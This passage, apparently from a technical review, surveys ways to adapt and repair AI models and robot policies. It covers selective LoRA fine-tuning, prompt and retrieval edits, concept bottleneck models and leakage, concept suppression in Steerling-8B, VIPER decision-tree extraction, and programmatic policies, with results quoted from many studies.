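Updating only some layers requires choosing which ones, and a plausible diagnostic can be a poor guide. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) used a diagnostic to choose three of seven groups of layers in an attempt to correct a classifier's remaining test errors. When the researchers tried all 35 possible choices, the diagnostic's choice ranked 11th, no better than chance. The differences were tiny, about 0.2 percentage points either way.

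*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic for choosing which parts of a robot policy to update for a new setting. The policies take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The method uses ten unlabelled observations from the new setting to estimate how much each part of the network will have to change. It then gives the parts LoRA updates of different ranks and freezes those that seem to need no change. In simulation, one policy succeeded 73.4% of the time with this allocation, compared with 42.8% with a random allocation of the same size.

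They also tested it on a real robot arm. For each change, they collected 20 demonstrations, trained every method for ten passes through them, and ran 30 trials. For every change except the one where an obstacle hid the target, they then altered the scene again and ran 30 more trials without further training. Each pair of numbers below gives the successes out of 30, first in the training scene and then in the altered one.

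| Change | No update | Full fine-tuning | Selected parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting; then background as well | 5, 1 | 25, 9 | 27, 23 |
| Different object | 5, 2 | 24, 8 | 26, 21 |
| Reworded instruction | 5, 4 | 22, 11 | 21, 16 |
| Grasp by the spout, not the handle | 0, 0 | 11, 2 | 13, 11 |
| New cup and confusing background | 7, 3 | 24, 9 | 25, 20 |
| Target partly hidden | 4, – | 19, – | 16, – |

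For the reworded instruction, the selective update trained 0.04% as many weights as full fine-tuning. Ordinary LoRA of about the same size succeeded only 7 times. When the target was hidden, the diagnostic found no clear place to intervene, and choosing which parts to update did not help. Full fine-tuning may have done poorly in altered scenes partly because of overtraining, since all methods ran for the same ten passes. Syed and colleagues say their results do not show that selective updating beats full fine-tuning stopped at a better point.

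The diagnosis took about 90 seconds and the training 20 minutes on one graphics processor, against 55 minutes for full fine-tuning. This sets a demanding standard for interpretable designs. Reading and editing a policy saves time only if an engineer can do it faster than the diagnosis, the training and the recording of 20 demonstrations combined. The diagnostic can identify the part that processes language as the source of a fault, but it does not show what that part gets wrong.

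### Changing the text instead of the weights

Engineers can update a language model's behavior without any training by adding an instruction or a few worked examples to the prompt, the text that the model receives. Adapting to such examples is called in-context learning. In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to each question and adds them to the prompt. If an office moves, someone corrects the address in one document, and the model can use the new address in its next answer.

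People can read, correct and delete these texts even though the model that follows them is opaque. The model may still answer incorrectly when the text is correct. Knowledge in the prompt also disappears before the next conversation unless something supplies it again, as MIT News' *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* explains.

Deleted text can also return. Minji Park, a doctoral researcher at the Korea Institute of Energy Technology, describes a test of this in *Interview with Minji Park* (Smith, 2026). Park's team took 44 cases in which a user gave an assistant some information and later replaced it. They either deleted the old line from the current prompt or retracted it in the stored record from which later prompts are built. The two methods did equally well on the next answer, with only 66% to 70% correct, depending on the model. One turn later, the deleted line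 had returned in 31 of the 44 cases and the retracted line in none. An edit therefore has to reach the stored record to last. The team has not yet tested the system with live users.

### Unfamiliar games without new training

Models' ability to adapt with fixed weights has changed a great deal within 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan, preferably in few actions. In March, its designers knew of no other general test of this kind that AI had not yet mastered. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, two leading models of the time scored 0.43% and 0.18%.

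ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9% on the benchmark. In one of its near-perfect runs, the model used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of the levels. About 500 members of the public were tested, and the baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who completed it. These games require more adaptation than a small task change, because the player has to learn all the rules from scratch. An opaque model can therefore handle a good deal of novelty without any change to its weights.

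The model's score depends on what it can carry from one step to the next. When it could keep only its own visible notes, its best score was 62.7%. At the same effort setting, it scored 98.6% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long histories. The notes are fairly readable, with short lines that record positions, rules and planned moves, but correcting them would change only part of what the best version relied on.

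An opaque model can produce readable parts, such as programs, as it adapts. In a separate setup that let it run code, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it built a route finder, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists another system, Tycho, which can build a world model as a program and test it against evidence, and which scored 100% on the public games.

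The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, whereas people received roughly $13 per attempted game, before bonuses. The games are also deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most settings where robots work. For a robot arm or a fast video game, a small policy that needs retraining may still be the better choice.

### Models that write their own training data

A fact in the prompt takes up space every time the model uses it. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, which moves such facts into the weights by fine-tuning the model on text it writes itself. Given a passage, the model writes several implications, and a program fine-tunes it on them with LoRA. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Its accuracy is the reward, so over many rounds the model learns to write material that is easier to learn from.

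Before any update, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone barely raised this, to 33.5%. Adding implications that the model wrote itself, without practice at writing them, raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of practice, SEAL reached 47.0%, slightly more than the model achieved with material from the much larger GPT-4.1.

SEAL can also choose how to train on a new puzzle. On eight puzzles from an earlier ARC benchmark, a small model solved none from examples in the prompt, while 72.5% of SEAL's updates led to the right answer. The researchers had picked puzzles that were solvable with a good hand-made training recipe, so this figure is weak evidence about puzzles in general.

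Each trial update in SEAL's practice phase takes 30 to 45 seconds, and somebody has to supply questions with known answers. Repeated updates also cause forgetting. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) later tested SEAL on a sequence of passages and found that it retained only 1.30% accuracy. Rewarding the model for retention raised this to 20.46%, which is still low.

### Noticing the failure and checking the rest

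LoRA tends to cause less forgetting than full fine-tuning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports one comparison in which LoRA moved a language model's weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning, which came with a serious regression. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* traces the forgetting that LoRA does cause to strong new directions that LoRA adds to the weight matrices and full fine-tuning does not. Scaling these directions down after training undid much of the damage with little loss of the new skill, but the directions can accumulate when engineers fine-tune a model repeatedly.

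Engineers can undo a LoRA update by subtracting $BA$ from the weights, which recovers the old model. They can also keep one update per environment and switch between them, which preserves the old behaviour exactly as long as there is a way to identify the current environment.

If one model has to serve both the old and new situations, it needs protection against forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients*, Cho, Chunara and Cha (2026) have the original model generate new test inputs from a few saved examples and record its answers. Their training method then shrinks any weight change that conflicts with those answers. It reduced forgetting more than existing methods did across five language models. A behaviour that none of the generated inputs bring out could still change unnoticed.

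All these methods require someone to notice that the system is failing and then find examples or write a text that corrects it. They then have to test the system well beyond the case they fixed, because nobody can tell from the new weights what else has changed. A narrow test can be misleading. After full fine-tuning for new lighting, the robot arm succeeded in 25 of 30 trials, but in only 9 when the background changed too.

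## Models that decide through named concepts

Fine-tuning can repair a model without showing anyone what the model now responds to. A concept bottleneck makes part of this visible. It is a layer of named, human-readable quantities, such as "red wing" or "hooked beak", through which all information must pass before the decision. A neural network $g$ turns the input $x$ into a list of concept values $c$, and a second, usually simpler function $f$ turns those values into the decision:

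$$c = g(x), \qquad \text{decision} = f(c)$$

In many of these models $f$ is a weighted sum, so its weights show how much each concept counts. The network $g$ is usually opaque. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these models, calls the concepts only "ideally" human-understandable. A value labelled "hooked beak" may well depend on the beak, but the label doesn't guarantee that it does.

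### Correcting a value or changing a weight

People can adjust such a model by correcting a concept value, which changes the decision in one case, or by changing or deleting a concept's weight, which affects every case.

Take an invented example. A warehouse robot brakes whenever this score is above zero:

$$s = 3\,c_{\text{person}} + 2\,c_{\text{object}} + 2\,c_{\text{tape}} - 1.5$$

Each concept value lies between 0 and 1. The third concept is yellow tape on the floor, which marked the places where people crossed in the first building. The robot then moves to a building with tape along every aisle. The table gives its score with the original weights, with the tape weight set to zero, and with the tape weight still at zero but the other two weights multiplied by 1.4 to keep the total the same.

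| Invented case | Person | Object | Tape | Original | No tape weight | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat on a hook | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1.2, brakes | 1.2, brakes | 2.28, brakes |
| Empty aisle with tape | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8, brakes | −1.2, drives | −1.08, drives |
| Half-hidden person, tape | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1.7, brakes | −0.3, drives | 0.18, brakes |

An operator who finds the robot stuck in front of the coat can set the person value to 0. The score drops to −1.5 and the robot drives on, but it will brake for the next coat too. The tape affects every aisle, so its weight has to change. Deleting the weight frees the robot in empty aisles, but the robot would then drive towards the half-hidden person, because the tape had been making up for a weak person value. Rescaling happens to fix this here, but in a real system someone would have to test the old cases to find out whether it worked.

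### X-rays and birds

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the older idea of deciding through named concepts and showed that modern networks could do this without losing much accuracy. One of their models graded arthritis in knee X-rays on a four-step scale, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Its typical error was 0.418 steps, against 0.441 for an ordinary network. Another model identified 200 bird species through 112 attributes and got 19.9% of the photographs wrong, against 17.5% for an ordinary network.

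To simulate a radiologist's corrections, the researchers replaced predicted concept values with the true ones from the data set. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. This needed no further training, but in practice an expert would have to correct every image, because the network would repeat its mistakes on the next image. Such corrections suit a clinic better than a robot that has to act several times a second.

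Supplying the true concept values slightly increased the error in one version, where Koh and colleagues had trained $g$ and $f$ together and given accurate concepts very little weight compared with accurate decisions. In that version, $f$ had come to rely on concept values that no longer matched their names well.

The researchers also used the bird data to test how the models handled changed backgrounds. They created a data set called TravelingBirds by cutting each bird out of its photograph and pasting it onto a new background. In training, each species always appeared against the same kind of background (robins against the sky, for example). For the test, the researchers shuffled the backgrounds. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the concept models 48.2% to 49.6%. Many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so in training the attribute appears against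 many backgrounds and is less strongly linked to any one of them.

The concept models were therefore more robust to the change before any editing, although they still misclassified nearly half the birds. About 7% of their concept values were wrong, compared with 3% on the ordinary photographs, which suggests that $g$ had partly learned the backgrounds too. Changing the weights in $f$ cannot correct what $g$ learned. Koh and colleagues stress that the benefit depends on the concepts and the type of change, and they would not expect it from an arbitrary set of concepts.

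### Removing a concept after a shift

Koh and colleagues needed concept labels for their training images. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2022) avoided this by converting existing networks. For each concept, they took 50 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, and found the direction in the network's internal features that best separated the two kinds. A new image's concept value is how far its features point in that direction. They then trained a weighted sum of these values, with a penalty that pushed most weights to or near zero.

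The conversion can greatly reduce accuracy. On photographs in 100 categories, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0% because the available concepts could not distinguish the finer categories. The researchers recovered most of the lost accuracy, reaching 68.0%, by adding a second path directly from the features to the decision. That path bypasses the named concepts, so strictly speaking the hybrid is no longer a bottleneck.

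They then tried deleting concepts after a change in the data. In one of the ten scenarios, every training picture of a table also contained a dog, but no test picture of a table did. Because the researchers knew about this shortcut, they set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero. In a second variant, they also enlarged the remaining weights, as in the warehouse example. The table gives the average accuracy over the ten scenarios.

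| Change to the model | Concepts only | With the second path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 65.7% |
| Delete the shortcut's weight | 68.6% | 67.2% |
| Delete it and rescale the rest | 75.0% | 71.3% |
| Fine-tune on the new data | 85.9% | 86.1% |

Deleting and rescaling used no images from the new setting and gave almost half the improvement that fine-tuning did. The edit helped less in the hybrid model, probably because information about the dog still reached the decision through the second path.

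Knowing the shortcut in advance is a big advantage, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues also asked 30 volunteer machine-learning practitioners and researchers to find it. For each of nine scenarios, the volunteers saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for the affected class and chose which to delete. Nobody told them what had changed or how accurate the model was. On average, they deleted 3.65 concepts and took 34 seconds per scenario.

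Volunteers raised the model's accuracy from 62.0% to 71.9% by choosing concepts to delete. Deleting the same number at random instead lowered it to 60.4%, so the volunteers' judgement mattered. A program that used the test data to pick the best deletions reached 74.0%, and fine-tuning reached 82.4%. Each of the 30 volunteers raised average accuracy across the scenarios, but only eight raised it in every scenario.

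The edit took half a minute and no new data, while the robot arm needed 20 demonstrations and 20 minutes of training for a selective update. But the display had already shown which class was affected, which is a large part of finding a fault. The accuracies are for that class alone, so they do not measure side effects on the others. Fine-tuning also raised accuracy about twice as much. Such an edit is most useful when examples from the new setting do not exist yet, or while someone is collecting them.

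Setting a weight to zero also gives a different model from one trained without the concept, because training adjusted all the other weights while the concept was present. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) derives formulas that approximate the model trained without the concept, with no need to retrain. They estimate its weights from how the existing weights would change if the concept's share of the training objective changed slightly.

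### How researchers corrected the Pong agent

A policy usually needs more than the attributes of single objects. In Pong, for example, the right move depends on where the ball is relative to the paddle. SCoBots therefore have two concept layers. These are the agents that led Delfosse and colleagues to the Pong shortcut and that lost the least in Blüml and colleagues' altered games. The first layer lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position, size and colour. The second uses fixed formulas to compute relations from them, such as an object's speed or the vertical distance between two objects. A small neural network learns by reinforcement learning to choose moves from these concepts, and a program then converts the network into a decision tree that imitates it. In the experiments the list of objects came from the console's memory, so $g$ was nearly perfect and made fewer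 mistakes than learned detectors would.

Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects to stop the agent from following the opponent's paddle. The resulting agent scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for an agent without such guidance, and it could play when the opponent was invisible.

The researchers found the fault by reading the tree. To fix it, they changed the agent's inputs and trained a new policy for 20 million frames, as long as they had trained the original. They describe this as simply pruning a concept, although they retrained the policy in full rather than editing a finished agent. The corrected Pong agent took 5 hours and 42 minutes to train, the unguided one 7 hours and 41 minutes, and an agent that played from pixels almost 11 hours.

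The two-weight Pong policy from earlier shows why an edit might not have been enough. With a weight $w_b$ of 0.2 on the ball's height and a weight $w_e$ of 0.8 on the opponent's, someone could delete $w_e$ and rescale $w_b$ as Yuksekgonul and colleagues did:

$$w_b' = w_b\left(1 + \frac{w_e}{w_b}\right) = 0.2\,(1 + 4) = 1$$

The repaired policy follows the ball exactly. But if training had put all the weight on the opponent, $w_b$ would be zero, and rescaling it would have no effect. A tree that largely ignores the ball is close to this case, so someone has to train the missing behaviour or write the rule by hand.

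The tree showed why the opponent's coordinates should be removed from the inputs, but making that repair did not require a readable policy. An engineer could as easily remove them from the inputs of an opaque network and retrain it, provided that its inputs were objects rather than pixels. In games where agents now train in minutes, knowing why to make a repair may be more useful than being able to edit the policy.

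Delfosse and colleagues corrected the agent's behaviour in two other games by changing the reward, which also required training. In Kangaroo, they added a reward for moving towards the captured baby, and the agent then completed the level. In Skiing, they first rewarded the agent for being close to the two flags it has to pass between, and it learned to stop there. After they added a reward for speed, it scored −6,530, compared with −23,004 for an agent that played from pixels and −4,336 for a person. Named concepts made the new rewards easy to write, but the researchers still had to train the agent to see how it would respond to them.

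### Leakage

A concept's value often carries information beyond what its name describes, a problem known as leakage. When this happens, deleting the concept does not work as intended.

Suppose that people and tape appeared together so often in $g$'s training data for the invented warehouse that tape alone raises the person value by 0.3. An empty aisle with tape then has a person value of 0.4 instead of 0.1. After someone deletes the tape weight and rescales the others, the score is 0.18 and the robot still brakes. Anyone reading the weights would wrongly conclude that tape no longer affects the decision.

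With enough concepts, leakage can make the names irrelevant. Suppose that a network first computes a list $a$ of $n$ features, and that each concept value is a weighted sum of them, so that $c = Ga$. An opaque model might base its decision on some other weighted sum of the features, $w \cdot a$. The readable part can reproduce this exactly with weights $v$ on the concepts, because

$$v \cdot c = v \cdot Ga = (G^{\top} v) \cdot a$$

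and it only needs weights for which $G^{\top} v = w$. If there are $n$ or more concepts and $n$ of them are independent, such weights always exist, whatever the concepts are called.

Researchers can test for this by replacing the concepts with random words. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, did so with an earlier method that labelled each concept only in pictures of the classes it had been assigned to. On the bird data, that method came close to the opaque network's accuracy with random words, even though each decision used only one or two of them on average. A word labelled as present only in pictures of one species is practically a label for that species. When the researchers labelled every concept across all pictures, accuracy dropped sharply for both random words and real concepts.

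One remedy is to train $f$ on the true concept values, which contain nothing that could leak. Koh and colleagues included a version trained this way. It made the best use of corrections when they replaced all ten X-ray concepts, but without corrections it misidentified 24.0% of the birds, against 19.9% for the version trained as a whole. Some of the accuracy of concept models may therefore come from the leak.

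### Five concepts per decision

De Santis and colleagues limit leakage by allowing only a few concepts to contribute to each decision. They also take the concepts from an existing opaque network, because concepts that people or language models propose in advance may be useless for the task or impossible to learn from the images.

A second network, a sparse autoencoder, breaks the opaque network's features into candidate concepts, only a few of which are active for any image. GPT-4.1, a language model that can process images, names each candidate from ten pictures that activate it strongly and ten that do not. It then marks the concept as present or absent in about 1,000 pictures. The researchers use these labels to train a new concept layer and then a weighted sum, with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero.

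To measure how concentrated a decision was, the researchers multiplied each concept's value by its weight, ignored the sign, and counted how many of the largest contributions made up 95% of the total. For example, contributions of 6, 3, 0.6 and 0.4 give a count of three. They adjusted the penalty until this count averaged five. A single decision may therefore draw on more than five concepts, and any number of others can share the remaining 5%.

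| Images | Opaque network | About five concepts | Best earlier method at the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

The loss of three to seven percentage points is much smaller than with earlier methods. Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts that ImageNet required. De Santis and colleagues demonstrate a correction on a skin lesion that the model misdiagnosed because it had wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept's value to zero gave the right diagnosis. They do not report how often such corrections succeed.

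The limit reduces leakage but does not remove it. On the bird data, real concepts gave better results than random words when each decision used three to five concepts. With ten or more, the two were about equally accurate, so the names contributed little. Random words also remained far better than chance. De Santis and colleagues add that there is still no systematic way to check whether $g$ recognises a concept as intended or through some shortcut.

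Concepts taken from an existing network may include its shortcuts. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses a language model to score the candidate concepts, instructing it to give high scores only to those that are visible, useful and free of shortcuts such as the background. This removes an obvious source of error before training. But if the background still leaks into the remaining concepts, the user no longer has a "background" concept that would reveal it.

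### Language models with a concept layer

Classifying birds takes a few hundred concepts, but a language model may need to represent almost any subject. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, released a language model with 8 billion weights in February 2026 (*Steerling-8B*, 2026) and introduced its Clarity platform on its site in June. The company says that users can suppress or amplify concepts without retraining, and that this can replace thousands of safety training examples.

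Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the technical report, describes how the model works. Just before the model scores possible words, a concept layer splits its internal state into three parts:

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat{k}$, is a weighted sum of directions for known concepts, drawn from a library of more than 33,000. The second, $\hat{u}$, is the same kind of sum over a much larger set of concepts that the model forms during training without labels. The remainder, $\varepsilon$, is whatever the other two don't capture. The score of each possible word is a weighted sum of the numbers in $\bar{h}$, so it splits exactly into contributions from individual concepts and the remainder.

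To suppress a concept, the software pushes the internal state away from the concept's direction in several layers and then lowers the scores of words that the concept favours. The obvious way to do the second step, subtracting the concept's whole contribution, has a side effect. When Guide Labs subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because the concept had been holding them down. The software therefore subtracts only positive contributions. If $a_v$ is the amount by which the concept's direction raises the score $\ell_v$ of word $v$, and $s$ is the strength of the suppression, the new score is

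$$\ell_v' = \ell_v - s\,\max(0, a_v)$$

This prevents the side effect in the final step. But the push in the earlier layers passes through ordinary opaque computation, so the exact split does not predict all of the push's effects.

A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* raises the suspicion that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the named concepts had no effect on its output. The exact split partly addresses this, because every concept's contribution is a term in the sum that produces the score. But it cannot show that a concept's meaning matches its label. Guide Labs gives the example of a value labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Changing that value would alter the output by the predicted amount, but part of the change could come from the gender information, which the label doesn't mention.

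To limit such leakage, the company often replaces the model's own concept values with the true concept labels during training, and it penalises overlap between the known and the unlabelled concepts. It also randomly switches off parts of the remainder so that the model learns not to depend on it. However, the unlabelled concepts can still carry a lot of information, and suppressing a known concept may not remove related information from them.

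Guide Labs has measured how much the concept layer lowers performance. Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing. In training runs across three orders of magnitude of computing, the performance penalty was small and did not grow with scale. The larger models also predicted the labelled concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. Before training, the company had to label more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with concepts.

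It also tested whether the concept names make sense to people. Eight raters saw words that are unusually common in passages labelled with a concept and judged how well various names fitted them. The library's names, written by a language model, averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 or less for names borrowed from related concepts. This supports the labels, but it covers only 34 concepts and concerns the training text, so a trained model's value for "sports" could still respond to something else.

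There is less evidence for repairs. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) traces a harmful answer about explosive devices to the concepts behind it and then suppresses them. The company's *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* gives "a few examples" in which an intervention removed an unwanted concept. These demonstrations show that suppression can work, but not how often it does, or how much harmless text about chemistry or demolition it affects.

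Guide Labs has published the model and the software to run it, so outsiders can suppress a concept and look for side effects. According to the company's package page, the release does not include the training code. Outsiders would therefore need the company's help to compare the result with fine-tuning or with a model trained without that concept.

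## Policies written as rules, decision trees or programs

When a policy is written as rules, a decision tree or a program, people can read every step from the inputs to the action and change the behaviour by editing a line. The Pong tree that exposed the paddle shortcut is an example. A concept layer shows which named quantities a decision depends on, but much of the calculation around it can remain opaque.

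Designers can create such a policy by building a decision tree that imitates a trained network, by searching for a program in a small programming language, or by having a language model write the code.

### Copying a network into a tree

Training a decision tree directly by trial and error works poorly. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, tried an existing method on cart-pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and it reached about half the maximum score after 200,000 attempts. Their own method, VIPER, first trains an ordinary neural network and then copies it into a tree.

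In VIPER's first round, the network plays, and VIPER records each situation together with the network's move. A standard algorithm then fits a decision tree to these records. The tree's mistakes lead to situations that the network never got into, so in later rounds the tree plays and the network supplies the move it would have made in each situation. After each of these rounds, VIPER fits a new tree to all the records so far. At the end it keeps the best tree.

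Some mistakes cost more than others, so VIPER picks a situation $s$ for training with a probability proportional to

$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the total reward to come if the network plays on as usual, and $Q(s,a)$ is the total if it first makes move $a$. Suppose the ball in Pong is far away and the possible moves are worth 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79, so the best and worst differ by 0.01. If the ball is about to pass the paddle, the best move might be worth 0.80 and the worst −0.20, a difference of 1. VIPER would use the second situation 100 times as often, so more of the tree's branches deal with moments when a wrong move loses a point.

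For Atari Pong, weighted copying produced a tree with 769 nodes (questions and end points) that won every test game 21–0. Copying without the weighting required 7,967 nodes to reach the same score. The tree's inputs included the ball and the agent's own paddle but not the opponent's, so the tree could not use the paddle shortcut even if the original network did.

Bastani and colleagues also repaired a tree by hand. For a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in ordinary tests. Within each region of the game, the ball's motion and the tree's choices follow linear rules, so a program called Z3 could check all permitted starting positions at once. It found a case the test games had missed, in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle wavers from side to side, and the ball can get past.

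The researchers looked at this case and found a region $R$ of situations where the tree chose a clearly bad move. They added one question at the top of the tree:

$$\pi'(s) = \begin{cases} \text{safer move} & \text{if } s \in R \\ \pi(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They then ran Z3 again, which proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses.

This repair is unusually local. Outside $R$, the new policy makes exactly the same choice as the old one, whereas a training step on a network can also change its output for inputs that overlap with the training inputs. The edit can still have indirect effects, because a different move leads to different situations later, so the second proof was worth running. That proof needed exact equations for the ball's motion. Bastani and colleagues had none for Atari Pong, so they could not check the larger tree in the same way.

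A larger tree would also be much harder to repair by hand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that people can always list the rules behind any single move of a VIPER tree, but cannot work through a deep tree themselves. VIPER's controller for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes.

### Searching a small language

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, kept their policies short by restricting what a program could contain. The policies drove a car in the racing simulator TORCS using 29 sensors. Engineers often control such machines with PID controllers, which correct an error according to its current size, its recent total and how fast it is changing. Verma and colleagues therefore allowed only programs that switch between PID controllers, and used a search to find the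 constants and the switching conditions.

The search also starts from a trained network. It lists short program templates, fits their constants so that the programs imitate the network, and runs the best program on the track. It then adds the situations that program encountered, with the network's outputs for them, to the examples it fits, and searches again among similar programs until the reward stops improving.

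One resulting program controls acceleration using only two of the 29 sensors, the car's position across the track and its engine speed. It first picks a target engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1, which fits on one line:

```
target = 0.44 if abs(track_position) < 0.001 else 0.40
```

A PID controller then sets the acceleration. With $e$ for the target minus the current engine speed, and the sum running over the last five readings, it is

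$$3.97\,e + 0.01 \sum e + 48.79\,(\text{previous speed} - \text{current speed})$$

Suppose the track is wet and the car should accelerate less. Someone could adapt the program by changing two numbers in one line (the new values are invented):

```
target = 0.38 if abs(track_position) < 0.001 else 0.34
```

The second target probably applies for most of the lap, because the first applies only when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track. The lap times are consistent with this. On the easier of the two training tracks, the best program without any conditions was only 0.04 seconds slower per lap.

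The network was faster than the programs on the tracks it had trained on, with times of 54 seconds against 62 on the easier track and 1:50 against 2:39 on the harder one. On four unfamiliar tracks, it crashed every time, after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres, while the programs finished all four. The programs also coped better with faulty sensors. When the two sensors the program relied on failed half the time, the program drove 1,976 metres on the easier track before crashing, while the network drove 21 metres.

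The search depended heavily on what Verma and colleagues already knew about controllers. When they allowed any program in their language, 12 hours of searching found none that could complete a lap.

### Do programs break less often?

Results like these led many to believe that programs generalise better than networks. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) challenged the evidence for this view in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*. The researchers, from Levi Lelis's group at the University of Alberta and the University of Regina, work on such programs themselves. They re-examined three standard tests to see whether the comparison with networks had been fair.

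In the racing test, they suspected that the programs survived new tracks because they drove more slowly. The network's reward at each moment was

$$\beta\,V\cos\theta - |V\sin\theta| - V\,|d|$$

where $V$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ its angle to the track and $d$ its distance from the centre line. The original experiments used $\beta = 1$. Setting $\beta$ to 0.5 halves the reward for speed along the track but keeps the penalties for drifting off line. Of 30 networks trained this way on the easier track, 13 learned to complete it, and about 70–75% of those also completed each of two unfamiliar tracks. On the harder track only 4 of 15 learned to finish, but all four then completed both of the unfamiliar tracks that had defeated the original networks. On one of these they averaged 2:46 a lap, against 3:19 for the program.

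Cautious driving therefore seems to explain much of the original gap. But the networks remain less dependable, because more than half never learned to complete the track they trained on.

The second test was Karel, a set of small tasks in which a robot moves around a grid. The policies trained on grids of 8×8 or 12×12 squares and were then tested on 100×100. In earlier work, programs had handled the larger grid better than networks. But the programs could use only facts about neighbouring squares, such as whether the way ahead was clear, while the most common kind of network received the whole grid as input. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small network the same local facts plus its own last move, because a robot climbing stairs and one descending them can have identical surroundings. The table shows average scores on the large grid, where 1 is the maximum.

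| Task | Program | Network with whole grid | Network with local facts and last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Escape a maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Top off markers | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Mark four corners | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvest markers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

On four of the five tasks, the gap disappeared or reversed. This fits the result from Atari games, where giving an opaque network relative coordinates as inputs removed most of its fragility. The new networks did have some advantages, since the researchers chose among 216 combinations of training settings for them, whereas the programs' scores came from the original study.

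Neither the networks nor the programs were clearly better in the third test, where a car has to leave a parking space and the gap between the neighbouring cars is narrower than in training. On average, the networks succeeded 86% of the time in training but only 18% in the narrower gaps. The average for the programs, which were state machines that switch between a few fixed manoeuvres, fell from 26% to 16%. But 2 of the 30 programs solved all 100 of the narrower cases, and none of the 15 networks did.

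A later version of this work, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, makes the stronger claim that, with a few changes to their training, networks can match or exceed the programs' generalisation on all three tests.

Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to do better on tasks that need data structures, such as a stack or a queue, that networks struggle to learn. Their example is a maze with wide corridors and few walls. In an ordinary maze a robot can follow the wall on its right, but here it has to remember where it has been. Networks with a built-in memory scored 0.09 on a 20×20 maze and 0.11 on a 100×100 one. A method that used a language model to write Python programs produced breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that explores squares in order of distance and keeps the next ones in a queue. The program scored 1.00 at both sizes.

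This comparison has the same flaw the researchers found in earlier work. The printed program reads the positions of the goal and every wall from the environment and plans the entire route before moving, but the task as they describe it lets an agent sense only the squares around it. They acknowledge that breadth-first search assumes the agent can jump around the map. A fair test would give the program only what a robot could observe as it moved, or give the network the full map.

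There is little evidence so far that writing a policy as a program makes it more robust than other kinds of policy with the same inputs and reward. A program may still be easier to repair, and the limits that keep it short may lead designers to choose better inputs.

### Having a coding agent write the policy

Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent running on GPT-6 Astra, to write their policies. The agent read each environment's source code, which specifies how actions change the situation and what earns a reward. It then wrote a program, ran it and revised it based on the results, making up to 1,600 attempts per task. The finished program runs without the language model.

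The agent needed far less practice than reinforcement learning on most tasks. It reached 80% success after 1,789 actions in the grid world with the locked door and 3,651 in the four rooms, less than 1% of the actions DreamerV3 needed.

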